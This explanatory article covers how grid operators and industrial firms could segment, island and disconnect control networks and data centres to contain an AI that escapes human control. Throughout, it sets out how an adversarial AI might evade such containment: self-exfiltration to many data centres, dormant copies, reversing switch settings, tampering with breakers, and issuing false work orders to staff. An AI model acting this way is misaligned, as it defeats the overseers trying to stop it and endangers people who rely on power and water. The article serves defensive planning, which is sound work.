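# Isolating power grids and industrial networks to contain an AI failure in one infrastructure sector

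## How infrastructure is controlled and how parts of it can be isolated

In power grids, pipelines and water systems, isolation means disconnecting one part of a system from the rest so that a problem on one side does not reach the other. Utilities can disconnect a region of the grid to keep a blackout from spreading into it, or a control network to keep an intruder out. A few AI risk researchers now propose using the same measures against an AI system that acts outside human control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) lists network segmentation, network shutdown and the decoupling of infrastructure across borders among the ways to contain such a system.

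Whether isolation could work depends on how the parts of an infrastructure are connected. Physical links include power lines and pipes, while data links carry measurements and commands. Electricity is the clearest case, because both kinds of link run across whole continents and because water, gas and telecoms all need power.

### From the sensor to the control room and back

Operational technology (OT) consists of the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment. Its basic unit is the control loop, which NIST, the US standards agency, describes in its 2023 *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security*. A sensor measures something, a controller compares the measurement with a target and calculates a correction, and an actuator (such as a valve, motor or switch) makes it. A thermostat and a boiler form one such loop.

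An electrical substation, where transmission lines meet and transformers raise or lower the voltage, contains many such loops. For example, if a tree falls against a line, current surges through the tree to the ground. Measuring devices on the line send a signal to a protective relay, which detects abnormal electrical conditions. The relay sends a trip signal to a circuit breaker, a switch strong enough to interrupt the current, and the breaker opens. A battery in the substation powers this equipment, so it works even when the surrounding grid has no power.

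FERC's *Reliability Primer* (2024), by staff of the US Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, adds that relays often close the breaker again after a preset delay, in case the fault was temporary, and open it for good only if the fault is still there. It also describes backup relays, which have longer delays than the first relay and may disconnect a larger piece of the grid if they have to act.

The control room works on a slower loop and has no part in any of this. A small computer in the substation, the remote terminal unit, gathers readings from the relays and meters. A supervisory control and data acquisition system, or SCADA, then collects the readings from all the substations over radio, fibre or telephone lines, at intervals of 5 seconds and 60 seconds in NIST's example. An operator sees on a screen that the breaker has opened, and can send a command back the same way to close it or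 to open another. The control room also runs the energy management system, software that uses the readings to estimate how much power each line in the whole grid is carrying. It tests what would happen if the next line failed, and in many control rooms it also sends generators their output targets.

The difference between the fast and slow loops matters in an AI failure because it affects whether cutting data links would stop the AI. An AI that could issue commands through SCADA could open breakers across a utility's whole territory, but only while the data links stayed up. If it had already rewritten the relays' settings, it would not need a link. According to NIST, most devices of this type have local programming that lets them act without instructions from the control centre.

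Utilities' control systems once stood alone, but FERC's staff describe how companies have since connected them to corporate networks and the internet. The checklist in the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026), a guide to isolating vital systems, covers links to business systems, equipment vendors, cloud services, other utilities and the organisations that schedule generation. Each link was installed for a practical reason, so cutting it has drawbacks.

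### Why generation must match demand

A grid stores very little energy, so generators mostly have to produce electricity at the instant somebody uses it. Batteries are beginning to change that.

Frequency, the number of cycles that alternating current completes each second, shows whether supply and demand on a grid are balanced. The standard is 60 in North America and 50 in Europe. When customers draw more power than the turbines put in, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning generators, so they slow down and frequency falls. When customers draw less, frequency rises. Conventional generators on a connected grid all turn in step, so a change in one place affects frequency everywhere. *Balancing and Frequency Control* (2021), a reference document from NERC, the body that writes North America's reliability standards, likens the whole grid to a single large machine whose speed is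 the frequency. In an example from FERC's staff, the sudden loss of a large generator in Kentucky can make frequency dip from Miami to Toronto.

When frequency falls, inertia, the energy stored in the spinning mass, slows the drop. Frequency falls faster when the power shortfall is larger or less mass is spinning. Governors then let more steam or water into the turbines. If that isn't enough, relays cut off blocks of customers to keep the rest supplied, which is called load shedding. If frequency keeps dropping, generators also disconnect, because running at the wrong speed causes vibrations that can damage turbine blades. Each generator lost worsens the shortfall, which can cause more generators to disconnect. A chain of failures in which each causes the next is called a cascade.

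Despite that danger, utilities joined their grids together, largely to share spare capacity. A utility on its own has to keep enough plant on standby to replace its largest running unit. Ten separate utilities, each with a largest unit of 500 megawatts, would need 5,000 megawatts on standby. If they were joined, 500 would cover the loss of any one unit. Joining also let utilities build larger and cheaper power stations, and it evened out demand, since customers in different regions do not all peak at once. North America has four such grids: the Eastern, the Western, Texas and Quebec. Engineers there call each one an interconnection, while the term elsewhere is synchronous area.

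Interconnection also allows failures to spread. Operators cannot use valves to direct alternating current through a network. It flows over every available path, and when one line opens, its load moves at once to the others. Operators therefore keep a safety margin under the N-1 criterion, which requires that the loss of any single generator or line leave the remaining equipment within its emergency limits. After such a loss, they have at most 30 minutes to restore the margin. According to FERC's staff, most areas can withstand two or more losses at once. That is a sensible allowance for storms and broken equipment, but an AI could exceed it by opening a dozen well-chosen breakers in the same minute.

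### The vocabulary of separation

Electrical separation, or islanding, means opening the tie lines, the transmission lines that join one grid area to another, so that part of the grid runs alone. The island then has its own frequency, and its generators have to match its demand. It may well start with too much generation or too little, and if it has too little, the operators have to shed load.

If an island or the whole grid fails, operators have to restart it using generators that need no outside power, a process called black start. Most large power stations cannot do this because their pumps, fans and controls need electricity before the plant can generate any. Operators begin with the few units that can start alone and use them to energise the lines leading to the others.

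Segmentation divides a network into zones with controlled crossing points, so that access to one zone does not give access to the rest. The Australian guidance groups machines by how critical they are and how exposed they are to attack. Network isolation goes further by disconnecting the control network from all other networks while the service it runs continues.

An air gap means that a system has no standing data connection to other networks. The gap is permanent, whereas operators isolate a network only when the need arises. People can still carry software across an air gap on a laptop or a memory stick.

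Official documents do not use these words consistently. The Australian Signals Directorate uses "physical separation" to mean that vital and non-vital networks share no active equipment, such as switches, routers or computers. The term does not refer to power lines. The Directorate treats physical separation as a condition for isolation because a company cannot disconnect its control network from its office network if both run through the same router.

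### What each cut stops

Opening tie lines stops power disturbances from spreading, and cutting data links does the same for software and commands. Stopping all three requires both steps.

Suppose an AI has taken over the control room of a utility, Northern, which is connected to a neighbouring utility, Southern, by tie lines and a data link. Southern needs to cut both connections. If it only opens the tie lines, its lights can stay on when Northern loses power, provided it has enough generation of its own, but the AI can still try to reach Southern's control room over the data link. If Southern only cuts the data link, the AI can no longer send anything to Southern's computers that way, but it can still switch Northern's generators on and off, which will make frequency and voltage swing in Southern's grid.

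In *Weathering the Storm*, Stockton (2026) draws the same distinction from a military planning perspective. Stockton wants the United States to be ready to split its interconnections into large preplanned islands during an attack, and argues that these islands would be invulnerable to power swings and to extremes of voltage and frequency from neighbouring systems. Stockton also says that islanding cannot stop malware moving between utilities, and relies on cybersecurity measures across the whole grid for that. Stockton's claim of invulnerability covers only disturbances from outside, so an island with hostile software already in its control room can still fail.

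The two cuts can also interfere with each other. A utility that distrusts its own SCADA and cuts the links to its substations loses its normal means of opening the tie lines. Losing data links can also cause a blackout. In an example from NIST, the microwave network behind a transmission company's SCADA fails, and the operators can no longer monitor or control their equipment. A large generating unit goes offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance sets off a cascade. A badly prepared cut in the data links can therefore cause the kind of cascade that electrical separation is meant to stop.

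The usual remedy is to be able to operate without the links. *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology*, issued by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and three other federal bodies, recommends segmenting office networks from control networks, practising manual operation, and routinely testing backups, standby systems and "islanding capabilities".

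### Loss of control in a single sector

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines loss of control as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control", and in which regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". Control engineers already use the phrase for less severe problems. NIST applies it to a blocked or delayed flow of data, which a failed radio mast can cause.

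A sector-level AI failure is one in which an AI acts outside anyone's control across many operators of one kind of infrastructure, for instance through software that dozens of utilities share. If one utility's forecasting program goes wrong and the staff switch it off, that is not a loss of control, because the staff can still stop it.

Engineers may know exactly how to remove the AI but be unable to do so without shutting down equipment that hospitals and waterworks depend on. Removing it would then count as extremely costly.

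*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control more narrowly, requiring that there be "no clear path to regaining control". If a grid's operators could rebuild every control system from clean backups, but only by going through a month of rolling blackouts, the failure could meet the Safety Report's definition but not the Singapore one. According to a summary in Apollo Research's *All Governances Papers*, some definitions include failures that already happen in current systems, while others cover only highly advanced or superintelligent AI. The Safety Report's definition is more useful for a single sector, because much of the dispute there is about how disruptive recovery would be.

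Gruetzemacher adopts that wording and divides the recoverable cases into accidental and adversarial loss of control. Accidental loss of control results from speed, coupling or dependence, as when many AI agents interact faster than anyone can follow, or staff forget how to run the plant without them. In adversarial loss of control, the AI works against attempts to regain control. Gruetzemacher argues that an accidental failure stops once something breaks the coupling, whereas an adversarial AI adapts to each measure and may leave dormant copies of itself to restart when the containment ends.

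The first part of that argument seems right for agents caught in a runaway interaction, but it is much weaker for dependence on AI, which Gruetzemacher also counts as accidental. Operators who can no longer manage without an AI will still depend on it after it is disconnected.

Isolation also addresses only some of the causes of loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for loss of control: an AI capable of undermining control, a propensity to do so, and a deployment that provides the opportunity. For deployment, the report covers how critical the surrounding systems are (energy grids are one example), what the AI can access, and what it has permission to do. Cutting a network link or opening a tie line restricts the AI's access, and therefore how it can use its permissions, but doesn't change its capability or propensity.

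Gruetzemacher argues that hardening infrastructure in advance can turn a scenario that is impossible to recover from into an extremely costly one. The same reasoning applies to smaller incidents. A utility that has built its isolation points and practiced manual operation might be able to remove an AI from its control room with about a week of serious disruption.

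## Finding where the AI runs and what it can reach

Before cutting an AI off, responders have to find the computers it runs on and the equipment it can command from there, including anything it can reach with someone else's password. Disconnecting a control network from the internet stops a model that runs in a distant data centre, but not one that runs on a server inside the control room.

Responders who can't find where the AI runs and what it can reach may have to disconnect far more than they need to. Gruetzemacher expects that responders will sometimes be unable to identify the AI's computers, and that indiscriminate disruption of infrastructure may then be necessary. In the power sector, that could mean cutting links at dozens of utilities the AI never entered. A related problem came up in *Infinite Potential*, a wargame by the US research institute RAND about a cyberattack by rogue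 AI agents. Working out who was behind the attack emerged as a key need.

Utilities are not well placed to say where their AI runs and what it can reach. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who thinks most of them "could not reconstruct what an AI system read, what it did and why". On 17 September 2026, New York's regulator gave the state's electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to file an inventory of every way they use AI, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*.

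### What AI does in grids and plants

Most of the AI uses New York utilities have named so far are advisory. Utility Dive lists customer service, inspections and early warning of equipment faults at Consolidated Edison, which supplies New York City. The New York Power Authority analyses drone data with AI to manage vegetation, and National Grid uses a system called GridCARE to free up connection capacity for very large customers. None of these uses requires the AI to be able to open a breaker.

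An AI that only gives advice can still affect equipment if people act on that advice. For example, a forecast that is too low could lead operators to schedule too little generation. Hydro-Québec runs an AI prediction model beside its old one so staff can look into large differences between the two. According to Verdict, a business news site, the utility will stop using the old model once it is confident in the new one. That would save effort, but it would also remove the obvious fallback if the utility had to disconnect the AI.

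AI is also moving into the control room. In *Control Room of the Future*, Choi presents a US national laboratory's tool that uses a model running on the premises to interpret SCADA alarms. Larson (2026) reports in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* that the US Energy Department's Genesis Mission is paying for more tools of this kind, including some that support grid operators in real time.

The clearest case of direct control is Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, where AI agents made by the Japanese company Yokogawa run the unit that removes acid gases from raw natural gas. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone* describes how Yokogawa trained the agents in a simulator of the plant, connected them to the existing control system so that its safety functions would still apply, and extended their control in three phases until they ran the core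 process autonomously. The plant now uses 10–15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less power, according to Cook (2025). If the old controls still work, those savings are roughly what Aramco would lose by switching off the agents.

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by nine agencies from seven countries, describes where AI usually runs in such systems. Predictive machine-learning models tend to run close to the equipment, and some local controllers now contain small ones. Large language models tend to run in the office network, on data exported from the control network. CISA and its partners advise operators to keep an inventory of AI components and everything that relies on them, and to log the AI's actions under an identity that no person or other machine shares. They also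 advise limiting AI control of equipment without a human in the loop, because problems can escalate before staff notice. This advice is not binding, but following it would restrict deployments like Fadhili's autonomous agents.

### Four places the AI could be

If agents like those at Fadhili began to misbehave and the staff cut every link to the outside world, the agents would keep moving valves, because they run inside the isolated network. To remove their access, the staff would have to disconnect the agents from the controllers and return the process to conventional automation or manual operation. If the model ran inside a controller, there would be no link to cut, and the staff would have to switch off the AI feature or replace the device. CISA and its partners recommend preparing for this by giving every AI-enabled process a way to revert to non-AI control. Isolating the plant from outside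 networks is still worthwhile because it stops the agents from reaching other sites.

An agent in a utility's office network is easier to deal with. It might draft maintenance orders and hold an engineer's login, which also opens a remote connection to the control network. Isolating the control network from the office removes that access. Cancelling the agent's credentials helps, but is less reliable on its own because the agent may have obtained others. Isolation is least disruptive where the control network already pushes data outward and accepts no standing connections from outside, the design CISA and its partners prefer.

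After the control network is isolated, the agent can still write emails and work orders. A technician who receives a plausible instruction to change a relay's settings could carry it out by hand, so staff would have to confirm instructions through a channel the agent cannot use. If the agent had already installed software in the control network, isolation would leave that software inside with the equipment.

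The case closest to a sector-level failure is an AI failure at a vendor or cloud service that controls equipment at many operators. Each operator can cut its own link to the vendor, but this protects it only from the vendor's commands. If 39 of 40 utilities disconnect, the AI can still switch equipment at the fortieth, and the disturbance will reach the others through the tie lines. The vendor could stop the AI's commands to every operator at once by shutting the service down, if it still controls its own systems. Either way, some devices may stop working, because some products with built-in AI need an internet connection. CISA and its partners suggest that operators ask vendors in advance whether their products can run without one, and insist on controlling when AI features are on.

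Some of these services bypass the utilities. A virtual power plant is a collection of customers' equipment, such as batteries and factory machinery, that software coordinates to do the work of a power station. Utility Dive's *Google supersizes PJM VPP* (2026) reports that Google is expanding one to more than 1 gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, in PJM, the grid that serves much of the eastern United States. Whether or not an AI runs the service, anyone who took it over could shift a gigawatt without entering a utility's control room. The commands would typically travel over customers' own internet connections, which utilities cannot cut.

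Network isolation works best when the model runs in an outside data centre. The operator can remove the model's access by disconnecting its control network, without help from the data centre's owner or even knowing which data centre it is. The operator has to close every route into the control network, including vendors' links and the office network.

The data centre is also connected to the grid as a customer. In May 2026 NERC issued a highest-level alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), which requires utilities and grid operators to address the risks from large computing sites. The alert followed incidents in which AI training and cryptocurrency mining sites suddenly dropped their demand or made it fluctuate, according to Construction Owners' *NERC Issues Rare Level 3 Alert Over Data Center Load Risks* (2026).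 Those incidents did not involve a rogue AI, but an AI that could schedule its own data centre's work might cause the same swings on purpose, with no network access to any utility. The remedy would be to cut the site's power by opening the breakers that supply it.

| Where the AI runs | What removes its access | Who has to act | What it could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator's control system | A cut inside the control network, between the model and the controllers, or switching off the device that contains it | That operator | Cause harm through settings it has already changed |
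| A utility's office network, with credentials | Isolating the control network from the office and cancelling the credentials | That utility | Mislead staff with false messages and work orders |
| A vendor or cloud service that controls equipment at many operators | Cutting the vendor's link at every operator, or stopping the service | Every operator, or the vendor | Disturb the grid through any site still connected |
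| An outside data centre | Isolating the control network of each operator it targets | Each of those operators | Swing the data centre's own power demand |

Opening tie lines protects neighbouring grids but does not remove the AI's access in any of these cases. This protection matters most when a vendor's service has failed and some operators have been slow to disconnect.

An AI that resists control may also be in several of these places at once. An inventory lists the AI a company installed, so it would not show a copy the AI had made of itself.

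### Matching the response to the failure

Gruetzemacher proposes different responses to accidental and adversarial loss of control. For accidental failures, Gruetzemacher proposes circuit breakers, which are installed in advance, automatically separate systems when they interact too fast, and can be reset quickly by people. Examples include halts in stock trading during steep falls, the emergency shutdown of nuclear reactors, and the automatic disconnection of grid equipment when frequency strays too far. For adversarial failures, Gruetzemacher proposes escalating measures, which officials authorise one step at a time and keep in place until they have verified that the threat is gone.

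Both kinds come in three classes of severity. Class 0 covers targeted measures that affect at most a single facility, such as a kill switch or the isolation of one system. Class 1 restricts important infrastructure, for instance by shutting down cloud regions or segmenting or closing networks. Class 2 is the emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure, including power, over wide areas. Gruetzemacher expects it could harm billions of people by interrupting food, water and medical supplies.

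Of the four cases, disconnecting the agents at one gas plant is a Class 0 measure, and isolating one utility's control room from its office is roughly Class 0 too. Cutting a vendor off from utilities across a country belongs in Class 1, and blacking out a region to stop an AI is Class 2. Gruetzemacher also puts decoupling infrastructure across borders in Class 2, which seems too high for power grids. If two countries have prepared to separate their grids and each has enough generation, both can keep their customers supplied.

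The rule is to choose a class of response that would do about as much damage as the incident. Preparation reduces the damage a response does, so it lets people act sooner. A utility that can run for weeks without its vendor's link can cut the link on a suspicion, while one that would have to shed load within the hour will wait for proof.

Gruetzemacher wants circuit breakers to fail safe, meaning they disconnect if someone tampers with them. That suits a data link the operator can manage without, but it is a poor default for the link between a control room and its substations, because losing that link at a bad moment can help cause a blackout. An AI that knew about the rule could also tamper with a breaker to force a disconnection.

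In the first hour, a fault in a vendor's software may also look the same on an operator's screen as an AI hiding its intentions. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that recognising the difference is important, but leaves detection outside the framework. Until staff know which they are facing, it seems wiser to disconnect quickly, as they would for an accident, and reconnect slowly, as they would for an adversary. If the failure turns out to be an accident, the network will have spent some extra days in isolation.

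### Cutting the power to a data centre

If responders know which building the AI is in and the owner cooperates, the staff can switch the machines off without cutting power from the grid. Stopping the AI is harder if the owner refuses or has lost control of the site.

A utility can open the breakers that supply a data centre, but data centres normally have batteries and diesel generators to keep them running through an outage. Some also have their own power plants, and NERC's alert covers computing loads with generation on the same site. To stop one of these sites, someone has to shut down the plant or cut off its fuel. Closing an upstream gas valve might work, though it could also cut off other customers on the same pipe. Diesel generators can keep running until the fuel stored on site runs out.

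Blacking out the whole region would cut power to homes and waterworks while a data centre like this kept running. A more extreme proposal has a similar flaw. In a RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers detonating nuclear warheads at high altitude so that the electromagnetic pulse destroys the AI's hardware. Covering the contiguous United States at high strength would take roughly 50 to 100 detonations. Vermeer finds that the pulse might well disrupt power transmission, but that its effect on computers is highly uncertain because buildings, perhaps especially large data centres, shield them.

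Disconnecting large data centres can also destabilise the grid, because frequency rises when a large customer stops drawing power. Grid operators who had to disconnect several at once would want to reduce generation at the same time.

Even a successful power cut stops only the copies of the AI in that building. Gruetzemacher describes a short period, the self-exfiltration window, when a capable AI has escaped its developers' control but still depends on computers that people can identify. Cutting power during this window could be decisive. Gruetzemacher doubts that a failure would often involve just two or three data centres, because an AI that has spread beyond one has probably spread to many, and perhaps to consumers' devices.

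To keep this option open, Gruetzemacher suggests that all large-scale generation should have a physical emergency shutdown that people control and software alone cannot bypass, and that two people should have to authorise a restart. If regulators applied that rule to power plants at data centres, it would remove the problem of on-site generation, but it would not stop copies of the AI running elsewhere.

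### Shutting down the internet

If an AI has spread to too many data centres to switch off, another option is to cut the network between them. Vermeer examined whether the United States could shut down the global internet alone and at short notice to stop a rogue AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies. Vermeer considered three methods and found serious problems with each.

Shutting down routing would come closest to stopping all traffic. The internet is made up of separate networks that use the border gateway protocol to announce which addresses they can reach. If all the large backbone companies withdrew those announcements at once, nearly the whole internet would become unreachable. But most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and their monitoring systems would likely start reversing the change automatically. A capable AI might also set up new routes through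 smaller networks.

The domain name system, which translates names into numerical addresses, would be easier to attack. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. Stored copies of the records would keep most lookups working for about a day after the servers went down. The larger weakness is that names are a convenience for people, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly. This method might therefore hinder the people fighting the AI more than the AI itself.

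The last method is to disconnect the cables. Networks meet at more than 1,500 exchange points, by one count, and there are over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer judges that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most internet traffic, but that a complete physical disconnection is impossible in any useful time. Private links and satellites would still carry data. All three methods would only contain the AI, and people would still have to find and remove it without using the internet.

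Vermeer is pessimistic about global measures that one country takes alone. The paper deliberately leaves out more local measures, such as network segmentation and cutting power to data centres, but describes them as likely to be critical elements of an overall strategy. Isolating a sector also avoids most of the problems Vermeer identifies. A utility only has to disconnect itself, which it can do by unplugging its own end of each link, without controlling foreign backbone companies or finding every undersea cable.

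A global internet shutdown would be hard on unprepared utilities. Vermeer includes industrial control systems among the things that now depend on the internet, so for some operators the shutdown would be an unplanned isolation at a time someone else chose.

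## Dividing industrial control networks so they can be cut off

A utility can cut off its control network cleanly only if the network was designed with that in mind. In July 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate published a six-step procedure for this in *CI Fortify*. CISA and other allied agencies also back the guide, according to *CISA unveils a six-step blueprint for isolating critical infrastructure during cyberattacks* (Plumb, 2026).

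The agencies wrote it with state-sponsored hackers and criminals in mind rather than AI. Most of it also applies to AI, because disconnecting a cable blocks whoever or whatever was using it. The exception is an AI that a company has deliberately installed inside its control network, like the agents at the Fadhili gas plant.

### What has to keep running

The procedure starts with a list of vital systems, the smallest set of computers and networks that can deliver the critical service. The operator then identifies its critical customers, such as military sites and other essential services, and sets a target for how much it will supply them during isolation. The Directorate suggests stating the target in physical units, such as megawatts or millions of gallons of water a day.

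The target determines how much the operator has to protect. Suppose a utility normally supplies 900 megawatts, of which hospitals, waterworks and a military base need 200. To deliver those 200 megawatts, it may need one power station, a dozen substations and the SCADA system that runs them, but not its billing, trading or customer accounts. Supplying everyone as usual would require many more systems, each with its own links.

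The utility also has to decide whether to list its AI models as vital. In joint guidance on mapping control systems, the Australian Signals Directorate (2025) counts software and digital services as assets alongside physical equipment, so a forecasting model belongs in the inventory. If the utility classes the model as vital, it stays connected to the control system throughout the isolation. If the utility leaves it off the list, staff have to be able to schedule generation without it. Leaving it off is safer if staff have a workable alternative. If they don't, the model has to stay connected, and isolation won't protect the utility from it.

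### Layers, zones and buffers

Next, the operator groups machines into segments, each containing machines that are about equally important and equally exposed to attack. A relay protecting a transmission line should not share a segment with a laptop that an engineer takes home, even if both belong to the control system.

Many industrial companies begin with the Purdue model, a layered plan developed at Purdue University in the 1990s. Sensors and actuators are at level 0, the controllers that run them at level 1, and SCADA and the operators' screens at level 2. Level 3 holds systems that serve a whole site, such as the historian, a database of past readings. Office and corporate systems are at levels 4 and 5. Each level should exchange data only with its neighbours, so an intruder who starts in the office must cross several boundaries to reach a breaker.

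Companies usually put a buffer network, or demilitarised zone, between levels 3 and 4. The historian copies data, such as yesterday's line loadings, to a server in the buffer, where analysts in the office can read it. Firewalls on both sides block any connection straight through the buffer. An AI agent in the office network might corrupt the copy, but to reach the historian it would have to take over the buffer server and then get past the second firewall. The inner side of the buffer is also a convenient isolation point. If staff unplug it, the analysts stop getting fresh data but the control network keeps running.

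The Purdue model's layers do less to separate machines at the same level from each other. A company could have forty substations on one undivided network and still comply with the model, even though an intruder in one could reach the other thirty-nine. A sensor that reports directly to a vendor's cloud service doesn't fit the model.

IEC 62443, an international series of standards for securing industrial control systems, offers a more flexible scheme of zones and conduits. A zone is a group of machines with the same security requirements, and a conduit is a set of communication channels between zones. An engineer can make each substation a separate zone and write rules for each conduit, such as letting the control room send commands to substations but blocking contact between substations. Because traffic between zones has to use a conduit, operators can isolate a zone by cutting its conduits.

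The standards grade protection on four levels according to the attacker it should withstand. Level 1 covers accidents and casual misuse, and level 2 covers deliberate attacks by people with simple methods and few resources. Levels 3 and 4 cover attackers who use sophisticated methods and know control systems, with moderate resources at level 3 and extensive ones at level 4. The scale pairs greater skill with greater resources, which made sense when skilled attackers were scarce. A small rural utility could aim for level 2 on the grounds that nobody would spend heavily to attack it. That reasoning is much less safe now that capable AI models can supply the skill cheaply.

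Many companies have made little progress on any of this. *Only 13% of OT Network Segments Are Fully Isolated* (Kovacs, 2026) reports research by the security company Forescout, which found that control devices often share network segments with other company equipment. Forescout sells products in this field, so it benefits if the problem looks large, but its finding is consistent with the agencies' decision to write a guide that starts from the basics.

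### Mapping every connection

The fourth step is to record every connection between the vital systems and anything else. Vendors' remote access needs particular care because a vendor may have an emergency route as well as its regular one. The Australian Signals Directorate also wants operators to note where their traffic crosses networks they don't control, such as a telephone company's lines or mobile and satellite links.

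For each connection, the operator writes down who owns the systems at both ends, what information passes between them, and how long the service could manage without it. The last item helps decide the order of the cuts. Operators can cut a link at the first sign of trouble if the service could run without it for a month, but they need a substitute before cutting one they use every few minutes. The record should also include firewall settings, network diagrams and emergency contacts at the other organisation. When a utility stops sending data, its neighbours' staff need to know whether it disconnected deliberately or something failed.

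Such a map would be just as useful to an AI trying to get in. Utilities tend to keep such documents on the office network, where an AI with an engineer's login could read them and learn which links the staff plan to cut last. The Directorate tells operators to keep a secure printed copy of the isolation plan, mainly so they can still read it when their computers are down. Against an adversarial AI, it would also make sense to keep the most sensitive parts off the office network.

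### Physical and virtual separation

Isolation points belong both at the boundary of the control network, where they keep intruders out, and inside it, where they limit how far an intruder can get and let staff clean one part while the others keep working. Only the internal points help against an AI that is already in the control network.

Under the guide's rule of physical separation, vital networks share no active equipment with other networks, and nobody should be able to control the backup generators or battery supplies of vital systems from a less critical network. The web edition of the guide, by the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), adds cooling and physical security to these supporting systems. An AI that could turn off the cooling in a server room might stop the SCADA system without logging in to it.

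Separate equipment is expensive, so many companies use virtual local area networks (VLANs) instead. With VLANs, one switch carries several networks. The switch labels each packet of data with a network number and delivers it only to the ports assigned to that number, so each network works as though it had its own switch.

The Directorate describes controls of this kind as "minimally effective" for separating vital systems from others and accepts them only as a temporary measure. The separation exists only in the switch's settings, so a technician's mistake or a flaw in the switch's software can join the two networks, as can anyone who obtains the administrator password. Unplugging the switch disconnects both networks, so staff can't isolate just one that way.

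That weakness matters more with an AI than with a burst of accidental traffic. If staff isolate a control network by changing a switch's settings, an AI with administrator access can change them back within seconds, perhaps while the display still shows the networks as separate. An unplugged cable stays disconnected until someone goes to the rack and plugs it back in. The Directorate has similar reservations about software that configures a whole company's network from one place. An attacker who took over that software could undo the separation everywhere at once.

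Where a company has to rely on settings for now, the guide recommends protecting the systems used to change them. Administrators should manage switches and firewalls over a dedicated network, from computers they use for nothing else, and there should be no route to that network from any less trusted one.

Complete physical separation is harder for a transmission company than for a single factory, because its substations may be hundreds of kilometres apart. If the company owns fibre-optic cable along its power lines, it can reserve particular fibres, or wavelengths of light within a fibre, for control traffic. Otherwise it has to rent capacity from a telecoms carrier, and the agencies advise treating that carrier as potentially hostile and encrypting everything, using a dedicated device at each end rather than the encryption built into the control equipment. Encryption stops an AI in the carrier's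 network from reading or forging commands, but the AI could still block them, so the company needs a plan for running its substations when the carrier's links are down.

Some services cannot work without the internet. For these, the guide recommends a stronger boundary and the ability to rebuild the vital systems quickly, since the operator can't isolate them from an attacker. Virtual power plants that send commands over customers' internet connections seem to belong in this group. This is a problem because a single failure in such a service could affect thousands of sites.

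### Shared services that defeat isolation

A control network with its own switches and cables can still stop working when staff disconnect it from the office, because its computers rely on services that run there. The Directorate lists the common ones, most of which are so routine that staff rarely think about them.

Many companies keep all their accounts in one directory, usually Microsoft's Active Directory, which control-room computers check when an operator signs in. After the control network is cut off from that directory, operators who are already signed in may be able to continue, but the next shift may be unable to log in. A shared directory is also a danger before the cut, because an AI that gains administrator rights over it on the office network can give itself an account on the control network, and the firewall may let it through as a legitimate user.

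Name lookup translates a computer's name into its network address, and a related service assigns those addresses. If both services run on the office network, control computers may be unable to find one another once the control network is cut off. Certificate services confirm machines' identities so that they can set up encrypted connections. If a certificate expires and nothing on the isolated side can renew it, the machines may stop communicating.

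Control networks also need accurate time, and many take it from a corporate server or the internet. If that source is cut off, their clocks drift apart. At first this only makes it hard to tell the order in which breakers opened, but equipment that compares measurements taken at the same instant in different places can later give wrong results.

Shared storage and shared host computers can cause failures as soon as the link to the office network is cut. Companies often run many virtual computers on one physical machine and keep their disks on a central storage system. If the SCADA server is one of these virtual computers and the storage is on the office side, cutting the link takes SCADA down. Backups and document stores cause trouble later, when a controller breaks and the only copy of its configuration is on the office side.

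To keep working when isolated, a control network needs its own copy of each service it relies on. A test will reveal some missing services within seconds, but an expiring certificate or a drifting clock may take days or weeks to cause a fault. An operator that isolates its network for only an hour every year can therefore miss these slower faults.

Operators also share people and supplies. The guide warns that in a crisis they will compete for the same vendors, repair contractors, incident responders, fuel and chemicals. This competition would be worst in a sector-level AI failure, because dozens of utilities would be calling the same software vendor at once, and that vendor might be the source of the problem.

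### The five stages of a cut

Disconnecting everything at the first suspicion would be disruptive, so the agencies recommend a staged plan. They illustrate it with a fictitious electricity transmission company that writes down in advance what would trigger each stage. The guide specifies only what each stage cuts, and the table adds the manual work a typical transmission company would probably face.

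| Stage | What the company cuts | Work that becomes manual |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Access for remote workers, who reach the control network through intermediate computers called jump hosts | Engineers travel to the site to change settings or diagnose faults |
| 2 | Remote access from the company's own premises | Staff leave their desks and use terminals inside the control network |
| 3 | All connections between the control network and the company's other networks | Staff pass on meter readings, forecasts and maintenance orders by phone or on paper |
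| 4 | Lower-priority connections to other organisations' control networks | Operators phone neighbouring utilities to compare readings and agree on switching |
| 5 | Every remaining connection between the vital systems and the outside | Operators exchange schedules and instructions with the regional system operator by phone and enter them by hand |

The first two stages cause little disruption beyond inconveniencing engineers, and they close routes that a person or an AI with stolen credentials would be likely to use. Stage 3 cuts the control system off from an AI in the office network and from any cloud service that connects through the office. It also stops the flow of data that the rest of the business depends on.

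The later stages cut off readings from neighbouring grids, which the energy management system partly relies on near the company's borders. Without these readings, operators have less warning that a problem on a neighbouring grid is about to overload one of their own lines, so they would sensibly run the grid with a larger safety margin. They also need a telephone system that doesn't run over the networks they have just disconnected.

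The control room and the company's own substations seem to stay connected through all five stages, since both are vital systems. That would let operators keep managing the grid, but an AI inside the SCADA system could still operate breakers even at stage 5. The company would need its internal isolation points to cut it off.

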